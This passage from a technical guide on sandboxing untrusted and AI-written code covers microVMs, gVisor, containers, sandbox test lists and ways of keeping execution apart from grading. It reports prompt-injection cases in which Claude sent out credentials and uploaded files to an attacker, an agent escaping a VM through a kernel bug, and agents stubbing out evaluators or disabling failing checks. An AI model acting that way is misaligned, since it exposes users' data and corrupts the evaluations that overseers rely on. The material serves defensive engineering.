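| File-heavy work | Firecracker | About 13,000 reads a second from a disk capable of 340,000 | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Reads of 4 KB, same server |
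| System-call-heavy work | gVisor | Simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long | Young and colleagues, 2019 | Compared with running without gVisor |
| Slowness that users noticed | Various sandboxes | 4 of 33 users | Prasakis, 2026 | Informal survey of current and former sandbox users |

For a grader, the start time matters most. HumanEval's example run has 32,800 answers. Starting a fresh microVM for each, one after another, would add at most:

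32,800 × 0.125 seconds = 4,100 seconds, or about 68 minutes

A large host that handles 150 starts a second would complete all the starts for the same run in less than four minutes. An operator can also start a pool of sandboxes in advance. Podala Narasimha describes Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that does this, and recommends a new sandbox for each session so that nothing passes from one user to the next.

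A virtual machine's memory overhead depends heavily on its monitor. Firecracker adds 3 MB to a 512 MiB guest, which is less than 1%, while QEMU adds 131 MB, or about a quarter. The guest's own kernel and file cache also use part of the 512 MiB. A virtual machine normally reserves its resources at the start, whereas gVisor can take memory from the host and return it as the code's needs change.

The factor of 216 applies to a very short operation. If opening and closing a file takes 2 microseconds on the host and 432 through the Gofer, a Python program that opens 300 files takes about 0.13 seconds longer, which few graders would notice. A build that opens 200,000 files would take 86 seconds to open and close them instead of 0.4. gVisor has since changed how it intercepts calls and opens files, so today's factor is probably much smaller. Timing a real job on a current version would help in choosing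 between the two.

Programs that mostly compute should lose little speed under either system, since their instructions run directly on the processor. In a virtual machine, system calls are also fast because the guest's kernel handles them, but using a device is slower.

A virtual machine can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. Company security teams also complained that their monitoring software on the host could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so they had to rely on logs exported afterwards.

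### SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on a Mac

On a Mac, an agent's code sandboxed with Seatbelt still runs on the host's kernel. Prasakis built SideKernel to give coding agents a separate kernel without making them awkward to use. Typing `sidekernel` in a directory starts a new microVM with that directory shared into it.

SideKernel's monitor is a Swift program that uses Apple's Virtualization framework. The guest runs a stripped-down Linux kernel from Kata Containers with an Ubuntu file system, and SideKernel checks both against fixed hashes. Inside the guest, a small Rust program mounts the shared directory and forwards network ports to the Mac. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude login to the agent's requests, so the login normally stays out of the guest. If the user first logs in inside the guest, SideKernel copies the login to the Mac's keychain and then deletes it from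 the guest.

Prasakis based the design on a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were about networking, setting up tools again, and sharing files. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real rate of sandbox use to be lower.

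He turned the complaints into 23 tests, each checking whether a sandbox has a built-in way to do something, such as copying an image into the agent's session. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12 each.

These scores measure convenience, and no test checks whether code can escape. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis developed SideKernel, chose the tests and ran them himself, although he fixed the criteria beforehand to limit bias. He tested it on only two types of Mac chip and one version of macOS. SideKernel supports only Claude Code, keeps no log of the agent's connections, and can't run native Mac programs because its guest is Linux.

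SideKernel is designed to relax its isolation in some places for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared directory. If the agent opens a network port in the guest, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac, which Prasakis lists as an accepted risk.

### Folders shared with the host

A virtual machine doesn't protect files that the host shares with it. In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI reported such a flaw in Claude Cowork, which it named SharedRoot. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Cowork on a Mac gave the guest read and write access to the host's whole file system, and relied on the guest's permissions to hide it from everyone but the guest's root user. The researchers' agent became root by using a known kind of bug in the guest's kernel. It could then read and change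 any file that the logged-in user could, including login keys, without a permission prompt.

A single kernel bug in the guest could expose the user's files without any failure in Apple's hypervisor or the monitor, because the boundary around those files was inside the guest. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that the guest could access only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. According to the researchers, this was not true for the guest's root user, though it may have been true for its ordinary users.

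According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. Newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who ran it locally remained exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw affected about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that local sessions are still available for existing desktop installations, but on individual plans only for tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026.

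Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least sharing the rest read-only. It also recommends turning off unprivileged user namespaces in the guest, because they gave the agent access to the faulty kernel code. Limiting what is shared is the stronger measure because it still protects the user's other files when someone finds another bug in the guest's kernel.

Even when folder access is correctly limited, code can damage whatever the user shares for writing, and it can leave links or settings there for trusted helpers on the host to use. In local Cowork sessions, the agent's file tool runs on the host, so application code, not the hypervisor, keeps it within the connected folders.

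### Credentials and the network

Code in the guest can use any password or token that the operator passes in. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. A virtual machine with an open network would not have stopped this if the file had been inside it. For this reason, Cowork and SideKernel keep the user's main login on the host, and Cowork's guest receives a token valid for one session.

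A list of approved servers can still let an attacker steal data through a server on the list. Cowork's guest had to reach Anthropic's service, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside researcher put a file containing hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account in the shared folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

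That proxy runs inside the guest. In cloud sessions, Anthropic enforces the list outside the sandbox, where even code running as root can't change it. SideKernel can block all traffic except to Anthropic's service, but it can't yet allow other individual addresses.

### Side channels and bugs in the monitor

Two guests on the same computer share its processor, including caches that hold recently used data for fast access. A side channel is a way to learn secrets from the traces that other programs leave in these shared parts, for example by timing memory accesses. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, use side channels. They need no forbidden system call, so neither the Sentry nor a guest kernel can stop them by refusing one.

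Many processors run two threads on each core at once, and these share the core's fastest cache. According to gVisor's security model, a flaw called L1TF could let one virtual machine read data belonging to another on the same core, even when the virtual machine is working normally. Fixes have to come from the processor's maker and the host's kernel. Agache and colleagues advise hosts that run code from different customers to turn off the second thread on each core, which reduces capacity. A person running one coding agent on a laptop faces less risk from other guests, but the guest still shares the processor with the host's own programs.

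The monitor, the hypervisor and the guest's kernel all need updates. An attacker who exploits a bug in the monitor gains the monitor's rights, so the monitor should run under its own unprivileged user ID with a seccomp filter, as Firecracker does. Control groups are still necessary. gVisor relies on the host's control groups to stop code from exhausting memory or processor time, and a host that runs many virtual machines needs them to cap the machines' processor and disk use.

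## How can you test a sandbox and choose its layers?

A sandbox can start without an error and still lack a restriction that the operator asked for. OS X, for example, accepted a memory limit but didn't enforce it. An operator can check for this by running harmless programs that attempt what the sandbox should prevent and confirming that each attempt fails for the expected reason.

### SandboxEval

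The 51 tests in SandboxEval, the suite by Rabin and colleagues, are short Python programs for Linux:

| What the tests attempt | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system, its directories and its files | 19 | List processes, users, environment variables and the root directory |
| Change the file system | 17 | Create, move or delete files, or change their owners and permissions |
| Communicate with the outside | 8 | Make a web request, send an email, upload to cloud storage |
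| Do damage | 7 | Use up the processor or disk, become root, shut the machine down |

The researchers first tried to generate the tests with three small versions of the coding model Code Llama. On average, only 16% of the outputs were valid Python. Removing the explanatory text raised that to 40%, but most of the valid outputs still didn't run properly, so the researchers wrote the tests by hand.

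They ran the tests in the first group as written, since these only read information. For changes to files, they only checked whether the code had permission to make them. They replaced the most dangerous actions with harmless ones, such as writing a few random bytes to a directory instead of filling the disk. The possible results for each test were "accessed", "denied" and "unknown".

On Dyff, each job runs in its own Kubernetes pod under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with resource caps and almost no network. Code in the pod could read details of the kernel, processor, memory, disk and network devices, but it couldn't list other users or processes. A search ten levels deep found 5,901 writable files, but the only writable directories were `/proc` and `/tmp`. Dyff denied all 15 attempts to communicate or do damage. The main finding that needed follow-up was the presence of keys in the environment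 variables.

Passing SandboxEval is limited evidence of safety. None of its tests uses a symbolic link, leaves a process running or involves a trusted helper, and none attacks the kernel. A test also counts as denied if it fails to return the expected result, so a missing Python package could look like a working restriction. Running each test without the sandbox first shows whether it can succeed at all. The researchers did this on a laptop for the communication tests.

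### A test list for your own system

These tests assume the limits from the earlier examples: 5 seconds of CPU time, 10 seconds of wall-clock time, 512 MiB of memory, 64 processes, 64 file descriptors, 10 MiB per file and 64 MiB of scratch space. Before the tests, the operator creates a marker file outside the sandbox and starts a test server on another machine.

| What the test program does | Expected result |
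|---|---|
| Loops forever | The kernel ends it after 5 or 6 CPU seconds |
| Sleeps for an hour | The harness kills it after 10 seconds |
| Fills 1 GiB of memory | The request fails, or the kernel kills the group and its `oom_kill` count rises |
| Starts four processes that fill 200 MiB each | The kernel kills the whole group, although no process exceeds 512 MiB |
| Starts 100 sleeping processes | The call fails with EAGAIN when the group reaches 64 |
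| Opens 100 files at once | The call fails with EMFILE |
| Writes 11 MiB to one file | The write fails with EFBIG, or SIGXFSZ ends the program |
| Writes 100 MiB in small files, then creates 2,000 empty ones | The calls fail with ENOSPC (full file system) or EDQUOT (quota reached) |
| Prints 100 MB | The harness stops at its output cap and kills the program |
| Starts a process in a new session and exits | After cleanup, the control group is empty |
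| Reads the marker by its full path, with `..` and through a link | "No such file" in a container, "permission denied" under Landlock or a separate user ID |
| Writes to the marker through a link in `/work` | The write fails and the marker is unchanged |
| Connects to the test server, a service on the host and Docker's socket | Every connection fails, and the server's log shows none |
| Searches its environment, `/proc` and open descriptors for a planted secret | The secret does not appear |

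The operator should test with the same command, account and harness as in real runs, because a test in a hand-built container won't detect an option missing from the production script. Evidence from outside the sandbox, such as the server's log, is also better than the error the program prints.

The link test needs a second part. After the program ends, the trusted helper should try to save a file at the path where the program left its link. This tests the step that failed in Judge0 and Claude Code.

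The test with four processes checks whether the memory cap applies to the whole run. mograder, a tool for grading notebooks, limits each process to 1 GiB of address space by default and allows 512 processes per user, so these two limits alone do little to protect the machine's memory. Its documentation describes them as the first of several layers, and the operator chooses the rest.

Non-malicious code can also trigger these limits. In a preliminary run for *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the smallest model got into a loop and filled the writable disk.

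To detect whether code reads the planted secret, an operator can use a method from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which measures how often agents cheat. The benchmark puts the reference solution and hidden tests in a directory the agent can reach, then logs every read and write there with inotify, a Linux facility that reports file access. Watching the secret file in the same way can reveal that code read it, even if the code never printed the contents. The method detects only access to the planted files, so the benchmark counts an agent that cheats in another way as honest.

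An update to the kernel, the container runtime or the harness can change the results, so the list is worth rerunning after each one.

### Keep running and judging apart

A sandbox can pass every test above and still let a submission forge its grade. *On safe testing of student submissions* describes the simplest case, in which a teacher's script runs each program and writes the grade to a file, and a dishonest student submits a program that writes to that file itself. Gradema's *Security of Autograder* describes how a Python program can call `sys.exit(0)` before any test has failed, which earns a pass if the grader treats exit status 0 as one.

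AI agents have used similar methods. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission. Another agent disabled a failing check in the code it was supposed to fix. An evaluation's result depends on the tests, the tools they run, the files they read and the reports they produce, so the agent must not be able to change any of these.

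Mareš shows why sharing a process is especially dangerous. Since 2010, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has combined a contestant's code and a small grader into one program for many tasks. In his example, the grader picks a secret number up to a million, and the contestant's code must find it with at most 20 questions. The grader keeps its count of the questions in memory that the contestant's code can also change. The contestant's code can save that memory and restore it later, which returns the count to an earlier value and lets the code ask more questions.

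Contest organisers gave the grader's internal functions obscure names and had it write a secret string at the start of its output. Some contestants still cheated successfully. Mareš considers further repairs of this kind futile and recommends a separation between running and judging:

1. The contest system compiles the submission in a sandbox. Any file the compiler can read may end up inside the compiled program, so the hidden tests must not be there.
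2. It runs the program in a sandbox with the input but without the expected answer.
3. After the program stops, a judge outside the sandbox checks the output.

For interactive tasks, the contestant's program can exchange messages with a separate judge through a pipe. Mareš suggests shared memory for tasks with so many messages that a pipe would be too slow, but says this needs further investigation.

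The same separation works for HumanEval's exercise about odd numbers in even positions. The sandbox contains the answer, a list of inputs and this script:

```python
import json
from answer import solution

with open("inputs.json") as f:
    inputs = json.load(f)
with open("results.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump([solution(x) for x in inputs], f)
```

After killing every process from the run, the harness opens `results.json` safely and compares its contents with the expected values, such as 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. The submission can still replace the script or write the results file itself, but that doesn't help it pass, because it must still supply the right values and the sandbox doesn't contain them.

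Tests for a whole software project often have to run alongside the code they test. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, therefore limits what that code can affect. Its grader rebuilds the program from source, ignoring any compiled files the agent left. It runs the program as an unprivileged user who can't read the expected outputs or write the reward, and it ends the agent's processes before computing the score. A step scores zero if fewer tests run than expected, so the agent can't pass by stopping tests. During development, the researchers attacked their own graders with submissions designed to earn a reward without doing the work.

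Answers can also leak through the task's files or through feedback. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agentic benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, because agents could find solutions in the Git history or on the web. Laguna's developers removed the history from the affected images. Mareš calculates that if a contest reports time and memory for every test, each submission can reveal about 13 bits about each hidden input, 8 through its memory use and 5 through its running time. Reporting only the totals or maximums reduces this leak.

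### How limits change scores

A limit can make correct code fail, and this can change a benchmark score by more than the gap between two models on a leaderboard. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. It used six resource settings, ranging from the benchmark's recommended amounts to no cap.

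| Resources | Tasks that failed for infrastructure reasons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amounts, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amounts | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

At the strict setting, the system could kill a container for a brief peak in memory use. Raising the cap to three times the recommended amount prevented many of these failures, but most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Memory beyond that let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so 6 points is about five tasks.

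The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, where scores rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems with five times the memory. Anthropic replicated the main finding on several of its own models but did not test others rigorously. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the resource settings match.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's calibration method to choose limits high enough not to affect scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time.

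Short deadlines can also distort comparisons between models by favouring faster ones. The study of local models mentioned above doubled its benchmark's usual one-hour limit because that limit disproportionately cut off the slowest models.

### Variation in timing

A correct program that passes on an idle machine may exceed its time limit on a busy one. Mareš (2011) writes in *Fairness of Time Constraints* that consistent time limits are hard to enforce because modern hardware and operating systems are mostly designed for high throughput. In a later study, he reports that random variation is usually no more than a few tens of milliseconds. A 30-millisecond delay adds less than 1% to a 5-second run, but about a third to a run of 0.088 seconds, the average for the original tests in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*.

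That study also reran unchanged programs on busy training machines and ranked their speeds against those of human solutions. On average, a program's ranking moved by 41.2 percentage points, enough to make a fast program look mediocre. The researchers therefore moved timing to a separate cluster that isolates each run.

Contest organisers reduce the variation in hardware settings. IOI's *Grading Environment* (2025) specifies grading machines identical to the contestants', but with automatic speed changes and the second thread on each core turned off. ucw.cz's manual for isolate also recommends keeping each run on one core and turning off swap.

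Another option is to count the instructions a program executes. Dietrich and Kostka (2025), in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests*, explain that conventional timing is accurate to within a few percent only if each machine judges one program at a time. Instruction counts depend much less on other programs, so one machine can judge several submissions in parallel. When the Polish Olympiad in Informatics re-evaluated its 2008 first-round submissions this way, the results correlated above 0.998 with those from conventional timing. But instruction counts don't include the time a program spends waiting for memory, and a sleeping program executes no instructions, so the judge still needs a wall-clock limit.

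A simpler precaution is to base the limit on known-correct solutions. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, sets the limit at three times the slowest reference solution's time on its longest test. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which tests models on machine-checked proofs, runs every reference proof three times before setting its limits, because scheduling and memory pressure change the result.

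Benchmark settings vary widely, so scores are hard to compare unless researchers publish the settings. *Multi-LCB* (2026) allows 6 seconds of wall-clock time per test, 4 GB of memory and no outside network. *ProjDevBench* (2026) allows 8 GB of memory, four cores and full internet access. *Multi-LCB* describes its execution as deterministic, but a wall-clock limit can still give different results on a busy machine.

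Faulty tasks can distort benchmark scores as much as resource limits do. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. A harness should therefore run the reference solutions under its final limits before it tests any model, and record infrastructure failures separately from wrong answers.

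### Is a container enough?

Practitioners disagree about this. Mareš considers sandboxes built from namespaces suitable for contests, and thinks the Linux kernel's fixes for processor flaws such as Spectre are enough if the sandbox is sound. Containers barely slow the code, and in 2024 LWN found no reports of widespread attacks on them.

Containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel bug such as Copy Fail can expose everything on the host. OpenAI's researchers and Dyff both added gVisor to their containers.

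Gast and colleagues compromised university test systems, but their attacks don't show whether to choose a container or a virtual machine, because a leaked access token works equally well from either.

Which layers you need depends mainly on what else uses the kernel. A container can be enough on a machine that holds nothing valuable and runs one person's jobs, but it's a poor choice as the only barrier between strangers who share a host.

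### A researcher scoring a small benchmark on a spare machine

Suppose a researcher wants to score 500 short Python answers on an old desktop. The researcher reinstalls the machine, leaves personal files and login keys off it, and blocks its access to the laboratory's network. A namespace sandbox such as isolate then runs each answer with:

- 5 seconds of CPU time, 10 seconds of wall-clock time and 512 MiB for the whole control group
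- a fresh directory with a size limit
- no network connection and an almost empty environment
- only the test inputs, while the judge keeps the expected answers outside

*GlucoAgent* (2026), which tests AI forecasts of blood glucose, uses a similar arrangement with bubblewrap. Each case gets a new sandbox with one read-only input file, a private scratch directory and a fixed set of Python packages. Programs are limited to 8 seconds and 512 MiB of address space, and the sandbox contains no credentials or correct answers.

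The researcher should run one answer at a time to keep timings steady. Even if all 500 reached the wall-clock limit, the batch would take less than an hour and a half.

Code in an answer could still exploit a kernel bug to take over the machine, change earlier scores or read the expected answers. The researcher can copy finished results to another computer and reinstall the desktop if anything looks wrong. A virtual machine would add protection, but the desktop holds little of value.

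### An agent editing a developer's own files

A developer wants an agent to fix a bug in a project, install packages and run the tests. The laptop also holds login keys and other projects, so the file system needs the strongest protection. A suitable arrangement is:

1. The developer makes a separate copy of the repository and removes any passwords from it.
2. The whole agent, including its file tool, runs in a microVM that can see only this copy. If that is too inconvenient, bubblewrap or Seatbelt can provide a weaker boundary.
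3. Git settings, hooks and editor settings are read-only.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox allows connections only to the model's service and the package registry, and adds the login itself.
5. The memory and time caps are generous enough for the project's largest build.
6. The developer reviews the changes before copying them to the original project, and runs the tests inside the sandbox until then.

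If the agent has to edit the original directory, the developer should first make a backup outside it. Any file tool that stays on the host also has to open files with `openat2` or an equivalent.

The agent can still damage the copy or send its contents to an approved server. It can also write a harmful change that the developer misses during review and later runs with full access to the laptop. With bubblewrap or Seatbelt, a kernel bug would also expose the laptop's other files.

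### A service running strangers' code on shared hosts

A public service has to assume that some customers will attack it and that others have data on the same host. It should give each run a new microVM, or use gVisor if flexible memory use matters more. Inside the sandbox, the code runs as an ordinary user with a read-only system image, limited scratch space and no network by default. On the host, a control group limits the resources of the whole virtual machine, and the virtual machine monitor runs under a separate user ID with a system-call filter.

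The service should keep its database, job queue and judge on separate machines, with their own passwords. Judge0's flaws show that attackers may go through these parts instead of breaking the virtual machine. Jobs with tight time limits need reserved machines, because other customers' work would affect their timing.

Dyff has comparable layers and gives each job only a read-only copy of its data. But a configuration choice exposed its keys, and none of those layers could correct that choice. The service should therefore run the test list on every new version before customers use it.

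Bugs in the monitor, gVisor or the host's kernel can still let one customer reach another, so the operator has to install updates quickly. Side channels also pose some risk, even with the second thread on each core turned off, so customers with especially sensitive data need their own hosts.
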